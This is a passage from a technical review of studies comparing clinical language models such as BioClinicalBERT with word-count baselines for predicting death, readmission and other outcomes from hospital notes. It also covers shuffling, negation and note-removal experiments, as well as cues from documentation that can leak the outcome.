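Roussinov, Conkie and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text*, found a similar tie on much longer documents. They took discharge summaries from about 46,000 hospital stays in MIMIC-III, with an average length of 2,000 tokens, and predicted ten outcomes, each of them death or readmission within some period. They fine-tuned the Alsentzer model on segments of the summary and used a small recurrent network to combine the segments' vectors. Its rivals included logistic regression on word counts and a model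 that averaged word vectors, much like fastText. The AUROCs for two of the outcomes were:

| Text | Outcome within 30 days | Word counts | Averaged vectors | Alsentzer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full summary | Readmission | 0.713 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Full summary | Death | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.876 |
| First 512 tokens | Readmission | – | 0.694 | 0.697 |
| First 512 tokens | Death | – | 0.783 | 0.827 |
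| Last 512 tokens | Readmission | – | 0.670 | 0.680 |
| Last 512 tokens | Death | – | 0.782 | 0.849 |
| Random 512 tokens | Readmission | – | 0.678 | 0.684 |
| Random 512 tokens | Death | – | 0.791 | 0.808 |

Short phrases account for nearly all of the gap between the transformer and word counts on full summaries, which Roussinov and colleagues present as convincing evidence that deep learning beats bag-of-words models. Their model with averaged vectors is additive, like fastText, and it did as well as the transformer, so deep learning can't explain the gap. The word-count model used single words only, while the averaged model also had vectors for phrases of two and three words. When they restricted the averaged model to single words, its AUROC fell by 3.2 percent on average, nearly to the level of the word-count model, which had been about 3.5 percent lower. A baseline that counted short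 phrases might therefore have matched the transformer.

The transformer did outperform averaged vectors when the models were given only part of a summary. Across the ten outcomes, its lead was 0.024 on the first 512 tokens and 0.030 on the last 512, based on the scores for each outcome, although the study's text gives 0.019. Roussinov and colleagues conclude that transformers handle short text better. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the lead was only about 0.005 on 512-token segments from random places. The transformer may benefit from the more regular structure of beginnings and ends, or from statements near the end about how the patient is doing and where they are going. The tests on short segments did not include word counts.

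Another experiment replaced the recurrent network with a simple average of the segments' vectors. AUROC fell by 2 percent, which was not statistically significant. Averaging followed by a single-layer classifier only adds up the segments, so this version could not relate a drug in one segment to a blood pressure in another. It still predicted about as well as the recurrent version, which could. Either combining facts across segments matters little for these outcomes, or 46,000 stays were too few for the model to learn how.

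### Discharge after spine surgery

*Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) reports that word counts easily outperformed language models at predicting which spine surgery patients would go home the next day. The researchers, who also audited a discharge model for shortcuts, used 2,000 postoperative notes from one Californian hospital system. Fewer than one in five patients went home the next day, so they judged the models mainly by F1 on that minority.

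TF-IDF with logistic regression predicted next-day discharge with an F1 of 0.48 and an AUROC of 0.79, and TF-IDF with boosted trees scored 0.47 and 0.80. The fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT scored only 0.30 and 0.56. A model that flagged every patient would also get an F1 of 0.30, and BioClinicalBERT nearly did that. It flagged 97 percent of the patients who were discharged the next day, but only 18 percent of all the patients it flagged were discharged that soon.

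The fine-tuned model probably did worse because it had hardly any training. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned it for one pass on a 10 percent sample, which is at most 200 notes, whereas the smallest training set at Mount Sinai had 10,000 patients. Frozen BioClinicalBERT vectors, used with the same kinds of classifier as the TF-IDF weights, did slightly better than the fine-tuned model, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.65. Cho and colleagues also masked discharge-related terms in the text for the conventional classifiers, which should have made the task harder for word counts. The study is good evidence that TF-IDF is the safer choice for a hospital with few notes and little computing power, but it doesn't reveal much about what BioClinicalBERT can learn from a note.

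### Suicide risk in veterans

The study by Levy and colleagues has a more demanding design. They matched 4,584 veterans who died by suicide with 22,657 who were alive on the same date, at a similar level of risk according to the score that Veterans Affairs already computes from structured records. The notes therefore had to predict what that score had missed, which helps explain why all the results are low. Levy and colleagues trained separate models for three tiers of existing risk and for notes from the last 30, 90 and 270 days, leaving out the final days before the death. The AUROCs from text alone were:

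| Risk tier | Notes from the last | BioClinicalBERT | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 days | 0.637 | 0.629 |
| Low | 90 days | 0.629 | 0.611 |
| Low | 270 days | 0.605 | 0.630 |
| Moderate | 30 days | 0.593 | 0.546 |
| Moderate | 90 days | 0.584 | 0.616 |
| Moderate | 270 days | 0.598 | 0.596 |
| High | 30 days | 0.589 | 0.604 |
| High | 90 days | 0.532 | 0.561 |
| High | 270 days | 0.523 | 0.519 |

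BioClinicalBERT did better than word counts in five rows and worse in four, and averaged 0.588 against their 0.590. The standard errors run from about 0.015 in the low-risk tier to 0.035 in the high-risk tier, so most of the differences could be due to chance. BioClinicalBERT's clearest lead was in the moderate tier at 30 days. In the high-risk tier, where a good prediction would matter most to the patient, word counts did better at 30 and 90 days, and by 270 days both models were close to chance. With structured data added, BioClinicalBERT led in four of the nine combinations.

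Levy and colleagues report that language models beat word counts in seven of nine combinations. For each combination, they used the highest-scoring of three encoders: BioClinicalBERT and two long-window models, Clinical Longformer and Clinical BigBird. This favors the encoders, because even three equally good models will score differently by chance, and the highest score will tend to be a lucky one.

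Other choices put the encoders at a disadvantage. Levy and colleagues froze all three, averaged the word vectors in each note, and then averaged the predictions across each patient's notes. In Roussinov and colleagues' experiments, the versions with a frozen transformer had an AUROC 9 to 12 percent lower than the best fine-tuned version.

The text may also have lost some of its context before it reached the encoders. Levy and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words, such as "the", "and" and "was", before extracting features. They don't say whether they also removed "no" and "not", which are on many standard lists of such words. If they did, "no plan to harm himself" would have become something like "plan harm". But the negations may have survived, because their list was probably shorter than the standard ones. Words usually on those lists, such as "any", "all" and "being",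 appear among the most important words for BioClinicalBERT. Even if the negations survived, a model pretrained on ordinary sentences received text with no punctuation and little grammar, so this was a poor test of whether context helps.

### A reported gain of 38 points

Alba, Xue and colleagues (2024) report a far larger gain in *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks*. They used 84,875 preoperative notes from a St. Louis hospital to predict six complications of surgery, including pneumonia, delirium and death within 30 days. Pretrained language models beat traditional word embeddings by up to 38.3 percentage points of AUROC, and the researchers credit the models' power in "grasping clinically relevant context".

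That figure is the difference between the best language model and the worst baseline for predicting death within 30 days. BioGPT, a generative model pretrained on biomedical papers, scored 0.862. Doc2vec, an older method that learns one vector for each document, scored 0.479, slightly worse than guessing, so BioGPT's lead over it doesn't show that BioGPT uses context. GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, scored 0.818 on the same notes, which cuts BioGPT's lead from 38.3 points to 4.4. The two clinical BERT models scored 0.850 and 0.855, which put them 3.2 and 3.7 points ahead of GloVe.

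The reported gain of 33.2 points in AUPRC is for predicting acute kidney injury, where BioGPT scored 0.478 and doc2vec 0.146. This gain also shrinks, to 3.7 points, when BioGPT is compared with GloVe, which scored 0.441.

A lead of three or four points over GloVe is still larger than the lead at Mount Sinai, and for death the confidence intervals of GloVe and the clinical models don't overlap. But Alba and colleagues did not test TF-IDF. GloVe reduces each note to a short list of numbers before it reaches the classifier, which can lose a rare but important word that a word count would keep.

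Weak baselines also affect reviews of the field. Sakai and Lam found that language models (they count BERT as one) consistently outperformed traditional methods in the studies they reviewed. That finding depends on the baseline each study chose. If many studies compared a tuned transformer with single-word counts or an untrained embedding, the transformers would consistently perform better whether or not they used context.

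### Other explanations for a gain

Pretraining teaches a model about individual words as well as context. Suppose the labelled notes contain "unresponsive" 300 times and "obtunded", which means barely conscious, four times. A bag-of-words model can learn a reliable weight for the first word but not for the second. "Obtunded" appeared many times in BioClinicalBERT's pretraining text, in sentences much like those that contain "unresponsive", so the model probably gives the two words similar vectors. What it learns about "unresponsive" during fine-tuning then carries over to "obtunded". This would improve its predictions even if it only added up words one at a time, without using context.

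Comparisons between models of the same design suggest that pretraining on clinical text matters a great deal. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* compared two frozen encoders on intensive-care notes, with the same 8,192-token window and the same kind of classifier on top. The general-purpose encoder reached an AUPRC of 0.239, and the clinical one reached 0.420. Watson and colleagues used triage notes and demographics from their emergency admissions, and got an AUPRC of 0.22 with general BERT and 0.55 with BioClinicalBERT. BERT can also relate words to each other, so the ability to use context is not enough to explain BioClinicalBERT's result. But pretraining on hospital notes may teach a model how context works in those notes as well as their vocabulary, and these comparisons can't separate the two effects.

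However, the gap between BERT and BioClinicalBERT in Watson and colleagues' data is suspiciously large. It was even larger when the models got no triage notes, only a basic set of vital signs, blood tests and other structured fields written out as text. BERT then scored 0.25 and BioClinicalBERT 0.80, while boosted trees scored 0.39 from the same fields. Unfamiliar medical words seem unlikely to cause so large a difference on data that are mostly numbers, so BERT may have trained badly. In Roussinov and colleagues' study, the general and clinical transformers differed by only about 0.01 in AUROC.

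BioClinicalBERT may also do better because it has many more weights than logistic regression, which let it fit more complex relations, including ones that don't depend on word order. If that were the main reason for its lead, boosted trees trained on word counts should get some of the same benefit, since they can combine words. But at Mount Sinai they did worse than logistic regression, 0.82 against 0.84 with the most data, and in the spine surgery study they were only 0.01 better. Letting a model combine word counts has therefore helped little so far, though useful combinations may still exist, because trees have trouble with thousands of word counts that are mostly zero.

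### A task where context clearly matters

It helps to know how large the gap becomes when the right answer does depend on context. Mascio, Kraljevic and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Text Classification Approaches in Electronic Health Records*, took passages of about 31 words from hospital notes, each centred on the name of a disease. The models had to decide, for example, whether the note affirmed the disease or negated it. The study compared BioBERT, BioClinicalBERT's direct predecessor, with a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on word counts. These are the F1 scores in percent:

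| Question about the disease | Word counts | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed, or negated or hypothetical? | 82.7 | 93.4 |
| Negated or not? | 90.2 | 98.5 |
| Hypothetical or not? | 91.7 | 94.2 |
| Current or past? | 96.0 | 97.3 |

BioBERT beat word counts by 11 points on the first question and by 8 on the second, where BioBERT fell 1.5 points short of a perfect score and word counts fell 9.8 short. Word counts still did fairly well on both questions, because a short passage that contains "no" or "denies" often negates the disease named in the middle. They fail when a passage denies one disease and affirms another.

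The same classifier also did better with word counts than with averaged word vectors on all four questions. This supports the worry that GloVe was too weak a baseline in the postoperative study.

BERT-type models can evidently use nearby context when they need it to predict the labels. Their lead is much smaller in risk prediction, which suggests that predicting outcomes such as admission depends less on getting each negation right. A patient whose note mentions sepsis, even to rule it out, is probably sicker than one whose note never mentions it, so a model that ignores "no" still gets useful information. Mascio and colleagues tested models on only a sentence or two at a time, so their results don't show whether a model connects facts from different parts of a long note.

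### Equal scores, different errors

Two models with the same AUROC may work differently, because AUROC measures how many pairs of patients a model ranks correctly, not which pairs. Suppose that Ann and Ben die and Carl and Dora survive. One model ranks them, from highest risk to lowest, as Ann, Carl, Ben, Dora. Another ranks them as Ben, Dora, Ann, Carl. Each model ranks the patient who died above the one who survived in three of the four possible pairs, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. If a ward can closely watch only the two patients ranked highest, it will watch Ann and Carl under the first model and Ben and Dora under the second.

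Chung and colleagues found a milder version of this. On the first 512 tokens, fastText and BioClinicalBERT tied on AUROC and had similar F1 scores, but fastText found more of the patients in the two middle classes, while BioClinicalBERT found more of the healthiest (class I) and the sickest (class IV–V). BioClinicalBERT also had lower precision in every class except III. Some of these differences may come from each model's cut-offs between classes, as at Mount Sinai. They would still matter to a hospital that used the model to find high-risk patients, and the average AUROC doesn't show them.

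Chung and colleagues also looked at BioClinicalBERT's 40 worst errors, in which it predicted class I for a patient whom the anesthesiologist had put in class IV–V, or the reverse. Three other anesthesiologists graded these patients from the same text. Their grades differed from the model's by about one class on average, while the original grades differed from the model's by three. So some of the model's apparent errors were probably mistakes in the record, or cases where the original anesthesiologist knew something the note left out. Both are more likely among the most extreme disagreements, so the result doesn't extend to ordinary errors. But noisy labels limit every model's score and can hide a real difference between a model that reads well and one that counts words.

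A small gain is equally hard to interpret, because AUROC is an average over all the patients with the outcome. BioClinicalBERT would lead by 0.01 if it raised the chance of a correct ranking by 0.01 for every admitted patient, or if it raised the chance from 0.55 to 0.85 for one admitted patient in 30 and changed nothing for the rest. The first kind of gain might come just from slightly better weights for common words, whereas the second might come from correctly interpreting the records of a few complicated patients whom word counts rank badly, which is close to what people mean by reading the whole patient. The Mount Sinai results are consistent with both explanations, and also with a model that did much better in some groups and worse in others.

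### How generative models compare

Generative models such as GPT are built to write text, but they can also be fine-tuned to predict an outcome. At similar sizes, they do about as well as encoders such as BioClinicalBERT. When Alba and colleagues fine-tuned their models on all six surgical complications at once, BioGPT did best on four and BioClinicalBERT on two, but the differences were small. In the spine surgery study, DistilGPT2, a small general-purpose model, had an AUROC of 0.59, barely better than BioClinicalBERT and far below TF-IDF. Cho and colleagues report that a more efficient fine-tuning method raised DistilGPT2's F1 from 0.32 to 0.43, but the precision (0.20) and recall (0.79) they report for that version give an F1 of 0.32.

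Larger models do somewhat better. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes generative models fine-tuned on full admission notes to predict death. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.856, and the best, with 8 billion, scored 0.889. The researchers also had a larger model turn each note into answers to 50 questions and fine-tuned the smaller models on the answers alone. The best score was then 0.869, about 0.02 lower than with the full notes, so the answers contained most of the information in the notes that was useful for prediction.

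Generative models can also extract information for a conventional predictor. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, published in July 2026, used notes from 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. A language model run on the hospital's own computers extracted other illnesses, the sites where the cancer had spread, and descriptions of the patient's physical condition. Survival models with these facts added ranked patients better than tumour stage alone. The C-index, which extends AUROC to survival times, rose from 0.64 to 0.72 for lung cancer and from 0.59 to 0.70 for colon cancer. The extracted facts also worked better than text embeddings.

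In that study, the patient's physical condition substantially changed how much tumour stage mattered to the prediction. The researchers could see this interaction because the two facts were separate, named inputs. If BioClinicalBERT uses such an interaction to produce a risk score, it is hidden in the model's weights, and comparing AUROCs can't show whether it exists.

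## What happens when context is removed from the text

If BioClinicalBERT relies on context, its predictions should get worse when researchers remove the context but keep the words. The simplest way to do this is to shuffle the words in each note, which makes no difference to a model that only counts single words.

### Shuffling at three stages

Researchers can shuffle text at test time, in fine-tuning or in pretraining, and each choice answers a different question.

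Shuffling the words in only the test notes shows whether a trained model depends on word order. The result can overstate that dependence, because the model may do badly on shuffled text just because it never trained on any.

Shuffling the words in the fine-tuning notes as well as the test notes means the model has already seen shuffled text when it is tested. If it still predicts well, the words are enough for the task without their order. A model fine-tuned on normal notes might still use word order, so this tests the task more than any particular model.

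Shuffling the words in the pretraining text shows what a model gains from pretraining. If a model pretrained on shuffled sentences is nearly as useful after normal fine-tuning as one pretrained on unshuffled text, most of the benefit of pretraining came from learning which words occur together rather than sentence structure.

### The experiments on general language

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, shuffled text at all three stages. They used RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and pretrained it on books and Wikipedia. These are its accuracies in percent on three tasks:

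| Task | No shuffling | Test text shuffled | Fine-tuning and test text shuffled | Pretraining text shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 86.08 | 68.11 | 79.96 | 82.64 |
| SST-2: is a sentence positive or negative? | 93.75 | 80.78 | 86.11 | 90.41 |
| PAWS: do two sentences with similar words mean the same? | 94.49 | 62.22 | 65.15 | 89.69 |

PAWS contains sentence pairs like "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse", so a model needs word order to do well. Shuffling the words in the test sentences cut accuracy from 94.49 to 62.22, and fine-tuning on shuffled sentences recovered only three points. A model with no pretraining scored 56.62.

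On MNLI, accuracy fell by 18 points when only the test text was shuffled, but by 6 points when the fine-tuning text was shuffled too. So about two-thirds of the 18-point drop occurred because the model had not been fine-tuned on shuffled text, not because shuffling removed information. A study that shuffled clinical notes only at test time would also mix these two effects, and could make a risk model look more dependent on context than the task requires.

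Shuffling the pretraining text did much less harm, with an average loss of 3.3 points across the tasks that Sinha and colleagues scored by accuracy. They also pretrained a model on words drawn at random in proportion to their frequency, which removed any information about which words occur together. That model lost 18 points. Most of the benefit of pretraining thus seemed to come from word co-occurrence, which would also be enough to teach a clinical model that "obtunded" and "unresponsive" appear in similar notes. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that BioClinicalBERT could beat word counts without using much context.

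In another test-time experiment, *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) measured how often a model kept its original answer after the words were shuffled. The researchers shuffled each text until no two words that had been next to each other were still together. For tasks with two sentences, they shuffled only one. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept its answer for 79 percent of MNLI examples and 85 percent of SST-2 examples, compared with 33 and 50 percent by chance. Its confidence also stayed very high, although crowd workers judged 94 percent of the shuffled sentences meaningless.

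Gupta and colleagues also report that models trained only on shuffled sentences did almost as well on normal sentences as models trained normally. Sinha and colleagues found the same on MNLI, where fine-tuning on shuffled text gave an accuracy of 82.99 on normal text, compared with 86.08 for normal fine-tuning.

Gupta and colleagues go too far, at least for a task like SST-2, in concluding that such models have trouble even recognising language. They reason that a reliable model should be uncertain about meaningless input, but a shuffled film review that contains "tedious" and "dull" is still probably negative. A model that only counts words would give the same answers after shuffling. Likewise, a shuffled note that contains "septic", "intubated" and "unresponsive" still describes a very sick patient. A high score from a risk model would be reasonable here, but it wouldn't show that the model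 understands sentences.

### The reply

Sinha and colleagues pretrained a model on normal text without position embeddings, so it had no way to represent word order. It scored 63 percent on MNLI, almost 20 points below the model pretrained on shuffled sentences. The shuffled model must have gained something from its position embeddings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that word order barely matters.

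Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that a model pretrained on shuffled text had still learned some normal word order. They took the model's vectors for two words from a normal sentence and trained a simple classifier to tell which word came first. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the normally pretrained model and 50 percent (chance) for a model without position embeddings.

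Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order. With BERT's tokenizer, for example, "app", "end", "icit" and "is" would still spell "appendicitis" wherever the word landed. These intact words are enough to teach a model that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance.

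Ravishankar and colleagues also argue that the earlier tasks were too easy. When they tested the same models on a harder set, shuffled pretraining lowered scores by only 1.75 points on average on two of the tasks, but by 8.1 on the others, which depend more on context. One of their examples is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a model has to know who did the explaining, which it can't tell from the words alone.

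The reply makes it less plausible that BERT-type models only count words, but it also confirms that a model can do well on many tasks with little knowledge of word order. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) attributes this to redundancy: scrambling has little effect when the words themselves make their order easy to recover or unimportant. Sentiment predictions hardly changed, while on RTE, a smaller test of whether one sentence follows from another, agreement with the original answer fell to near chance when order was most informative.

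For most patients, predicting death or admission is probably like judging sentiment, because a typical note contains many words that suggest the same outcome. That would be consistent with the small differences in performance between BioClinicalBERT and word counts. The patient with low blood pressure and a new amlodipine prescription is more like the sentence about Sid and Mark, but a test set may contain few such patients.

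### Shuffling medical text

Nobody appears to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 that shuffles hospital notes, changes their negations or deletes sentences and then measures the effect on BioClinicalBERT's risk predictions. The available evidence comes from other models, other tasks or made-up cases.

An older study, *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (2021), comes closest. It tested fine-tuned clinical models, including a ClinicalBERT, on text with changed word order, deleted words or added negations. ClinicalXLNet, whose pretraining involves predicting words in varied orders, handled changes in word order better. But the tasks included finding the relation between a medical problem and a treatment, or rating how similar two sentences are, not predicting what happened to a patient. ClinicalBERT also made errors when "symptoms" was misspelled as "symtpoms"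 and "severe" as "seveer", which doesn't change the meaning. A model's sensitivity to an edit is therefore weak evidence that it understood what the edit changed.

The same problem appears with whole sentences. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested generative models on descriptions of children with suspected appendicitis, after reordering the sentences without changing the clinical facts. Several models had an accuracy close to 0.5, and Llama-3.1-8b scored 0.475. A hybrid system that pairs a language model with a conventional predictor lost only 5.2 percent. Sensitivity to order is a fault here, because the diagnosis doesn't depend on whether the text mentions fever or abdominal pain first.

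For other tasks, the order of sentences carries useful information. *eTracer* (2026) reports that shuffling the context at test time reduced a model's F1 for detecting contradictions by 21.1 percent. The researchers think the model relied on how documents normally introduce a topic, expand on it and then qualify it. But they didn't retrain the model on shuffled text, so some of the drop may again come from the model's unfamiliarity with such text.

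BERT's internal representation of a text depends on word order. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) compares representations before and after shuffling by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. For BERT, the similarity was 0.890 when the text was shuffled in blocks of eight words and 0.724 when words were shuffled individually. A risk score might still change little if the final classifier gives little weight to the vector entries that changed.

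How much a model uses the order of the text also depends on its training data. In *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being* (2026), researchers trained BERT models to detect anxiety in online posts, then shuffled the posts' sentences. A model trained on one set of posts showed no meaningful change, while models trained on two other sets lost accuracy. A shuffling result for BioClinicalBERT from one hospital and outcome might therefore not hold for another.

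### Negation and deleted clauses

Negation is a more precise test than shuffling because adding or removing "no" can reverse a finding without changing the rest of the sentence. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that general-purpose language models answered most ordinary prompts correctly but did much worse on negated versions. Negation still moved their probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. A clinical model could similarly lower a patient's predicted risk by too little when "sepsis" becomes "no sepsis".

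*A Neurosymbolic Multimodal Framework for 30-Day Diabetic Readmission Prediction* (2026) uses BioClinicalBERT but tests negation in a different part of the system. The predictor combined structured data, BioClinicalBERT's vectors compressed to 32 numbers, and separate features recording whether the notes affirmed or denied particular findings. When the researchers merged "affirmed" and "denied" into a single "mentioned", AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.638 to 0.636. This fits the earlier suggestion that the mention of a condition can signal risk even when a doctor is ruling it out.

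Recall fell from 67 to 61 percent. AUROC barely changed, so much of that fall may have come from scores shifting relative to the cut-off, as with the different cut-offs at Mount Sinai. Removing BioClinicalBERT's vectors altogether gave an AUROC of 0.644, slightly higher than the full system's, so any context the vectors contained didn't help the system rank these patients.

*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (2026) deletes one statement at a time from four invented patient descriptions to test what the model's predictions depend on. In one description, deleting "dry silvery scales peeling off" cut the predicted probability of psoriasis from 100 to 0.12 percent, and the model predicted impetigo, a skin infection, instead. Deleting "itchy red rash" changed nothing. In the descriptions of asthma and malaria, which had several supporting symptoms,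 no single deletion changed the probability by more than 0.02 percentage points.

A model that only adds up clauses can appear to rely on a telltale sign in one case and on a whole pattern in the others. Suppose its log-odds start at −6. If one clause adds 12, the total is 6, or a probability of 99.75 percent, and deleting the clause lowers the probability to 0.25 percent. If four clauses add 5 each, the total is 14. Deleting one leaves 9, and the probability falls by only about 0.01 percentage points because it was already so close to 100 percent. To test whether the model does more than add up clauses, researchers would have to delete them in pairs as well as singly and compare the changes in log-odds.

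### Which notes carry the signal

Researchers can also remove whole notes, which shows where the useful information is. Husmann, Yèche and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Clinical Notes in Multi-modal Learning for EHR Data*, did this with intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. Their model combined hourly measurements, such as vital signs, with notes that a frozen copy of the Alsentzer model had turned into vectors. They then added the types of note one after another, from rarest to most common, and retrained the model each time. These are the AUPRCs for predicting death within the next 24 hours and death in intensive care:

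| Notes included | Death within 24 hours | Death in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.498 |
| All except physician, radiology and nursing notes | 0.314 | 0.498 |
| Physician notes added | 0.314 | 0.495 |
| Radiology reports added | 0.325 | 0.514 |
| Nursing notes added | 0.399 | 0.527 |

Almost all the gain came from nursing notes and radiology reports. When Husmann and colleagues reversed the order and started with nursing notes, those notes alone raised the two scores to 0.392 and 0.525. Other types of note also helped with a third task, identifying which of 25 conditions a patient had. Husmann and colleagues explain that physicians' notes mostly summarise measurements the model already has, while nurses and radiologists add broader context about the patient's state.

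The result for physicians' notes may simply reflect how few admissions include one. According to *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes*, only 18 percent of admissions in MIMIC-III have a physician note, while 73 percent have a nursing note. Notes that most patients lack can't improve an average score much. Husmann and colleagues considered whether nursing notes helped only because there were so many, and replied that in their example patients the model gave high attention weights to only a few notes. This doesn't show how much physician notes would add if every patient had them.

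Husmann and colleagues' main finding supports one part of the whole-patient view, that notes contain information about a patient that the measurements leave out. But the model may not combine that information with anything else, since a score that only adds up separate facts would also improve when the notes supply a useful new one. Their model weights notes according to the current measurements, so it could let a note change what a measurement means, but removing notes doesn't show whether it learned to do this.

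The useful fact can also be as short as one abbreviation. In one patient, a nursing note arrived at hour 45 and the predicted risk of death moved well away from the prediction based on measurements alone. The term "dnr" (do not resuscitate) had a high attention weight in the note. It is highly relevant to whether a patient will die soon, but a model that counts words could use it just as well. The encoder also processed long notes in chunks of 128 tokens and averaged the results, so it never compared words from different chunks.

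Some of the "broader context" may be ordinary measurements that Husmann and colleagues' model didn't receive. It had 42 structured features. *Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* used 767 types of structured event from the same database and found that adding notes barely improved predictions of death in hospital. With data from the first 48 hours, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.902 without notes and 0.903 with them. Husmann and colleagues' model rose from 0.855 to 0.871 on a similar task. The notes did contain extra information about readmission, which was predicted better from notes alone (0.730) than from structured data alone (0.699).

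### Selected sentences and repeated text

*Characterizing the Value of Information in Medical Notes* found that removing most of the text improved readmission predictions, though it should have seriously harmed them if the model needed the whole note. Logistic regression on all of a patient's notes had an AUPRC of 0.156. A model trained on only a fifth of the discharge summary, the sentences least similar to earlier notes, reached 0.194 with 6.8 percent of all the text. The complete discharge summary did better still, at 0.219, so the gain came from dropping the other notes, and the sentences cut from the summary held some useful information.

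An example from that study shows how easily an additive model can seem to combine facts. The researchers selected short extracts from the discharge summary of a patient who was later readmitted. The sentences most like earlier notes, which listed long-standing heart disease, gave a predicted risk of 0.19. The sentences least like them, which included new findings and prescriptions, gave 0.29. An extract of the same length with half of each gave 0.62. The model was logistic regression on TF-IDF weights, which adds up a contribution from each word after scaling for the length of the text, so it could not have interpreted the new findings in light of the old disease. The mixed extract left out part of each list, and some of the missing words had probably lowered the predicted risk.

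Much of a modern record is repeated text, because clinicians copy earlier notes and fill in templates. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, developed a program that deletes template text and keeps only the first instance of copied passages. It shortened the notes by 12 to 31 percent, depending on the group of patients. They turned the original and shortened notes into vectors with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much newer and larger model than BioClinicalBERT, and trained boosted trees on each version. The AUROCs hardly differed:

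| Outcome | Original notes | Shortened notes |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding after childbirth | 0.747 | 0.751 |
| Readmission, Stanford | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| Readmission, MIMIC-III | 0.712 | 0.708 |

The predictions evidently depended little on the deleted text. But this doesn't test whether context matters, because the program leaves most sentences whole and in order, and keeps one copy of any passage that clinicians pasted repeatedly. Deleting repeated text also made room for older notes, since the embedding model processed only the latest 32,000 tokens for each patient, and this could have offset any harm from the deletions.

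Like Sinha and colleagues, who fine-tuned on shuffled text, Cahoon and colleagues trained a new classifier on the shortened notes. Their result therefore shows that a model can predict these outcomes without the template text, but a model trained on the original notes may still rely on it.

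## Cues from documentation, and what explanation methods reveal

Template text in a note can predict an outcome without describing the patient's illness. So can statements about what clinicians expect to happen, what they have decided and sometimes what has already happened. Training doesn't separate any of this from symptoms and findings.

### Three kinds of cue

A leaked outcome is information that doesn't exist yet when the model makes its prediction. Suppose a model predicts, on the evening after an operation, whether the patient will go home the next day. If the researchers accidentally include a note from the next morning that contains "discharge papers signed", the model will score almost perfectly in testing. On the ward it will do much worse, because nobody has written that note yet.

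A clinician's judgment is a forecast or decision already in the record when the model makes its prediction. Examples are "Likely home tomorrow" and the do-not-resuscitate order that stood out in the notes of one patient in Husmann and colleagues' study.

Templates and local style differ between hospitals and departments in their headings, tick boxes, separators and phrasing. Suppose a model trains on notes from two hospitals, one of which treats sicker patients and starts its notes with a heading in capitals. The model can learn to associate that heading with death. It will then overestimate the risk of death at another hospital that uses the same heading for healthier patients.

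We can't sort these cues with a list of suspicious words, because the same word can belong to all three kinds. "Discharge" reveals the outcome in a note from the next morning, records a judgment in the surgeon's plan, and is template text in the heading "Discharge diagnosis".

### When a judgment makes the model redundant

*Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* lists words that raised or lowered the predicted risk of death in intensive care. "Poor prognosis" and "opacification" (a cloudy area on a scan) raised it, while "nsr" (normal sinus rhythm, a healthy heartbeat) and "transfer to step-down" (a move to a less intensive ward) lowered it. Opacification and heart rhythm are clinical findings, but "poor prognosis" is a doctor's forecast, and a transfer is a decision based on such a forecast.

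Such a forecast is valid evidence, because the doctor has examined the patient and may have noticed something that nobody recorded. But a model that mostly repeats the forecast has little to offer the doctor. Suppose a surgeon writes "likely home tomorrow" for 30 of 100 patients, and 24 of them go home the next day, along with four of the other 70. A model that flags the same 30 patients has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.86, but the surgeon learns nothing from it. It could still help a bed manager who has no time to read 100 notes, although a text search for the phrase would find the same patients.

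Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, measured how well clinicians' actions predict outcomes. They trained models on administrative data from 42.9 million admissions. Using demographics, information from admission and the first day's charges, the models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Charges show which tests doctors ordered but not the results, yet these scores are close to published scores for models that used the full record. The comparison is rough because the published scores come from other patients. A model with the full record may also reach a similar score by using different information.

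One check for redundancy is to count only the predictions that a model makes before clinicians act. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* did this for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a commercial record system, at four US sites. The model's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 overall. It fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers measured it against signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis, such as antibiotic orders. In correctly flagged patients, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians recognised sepsis, depending on the site.

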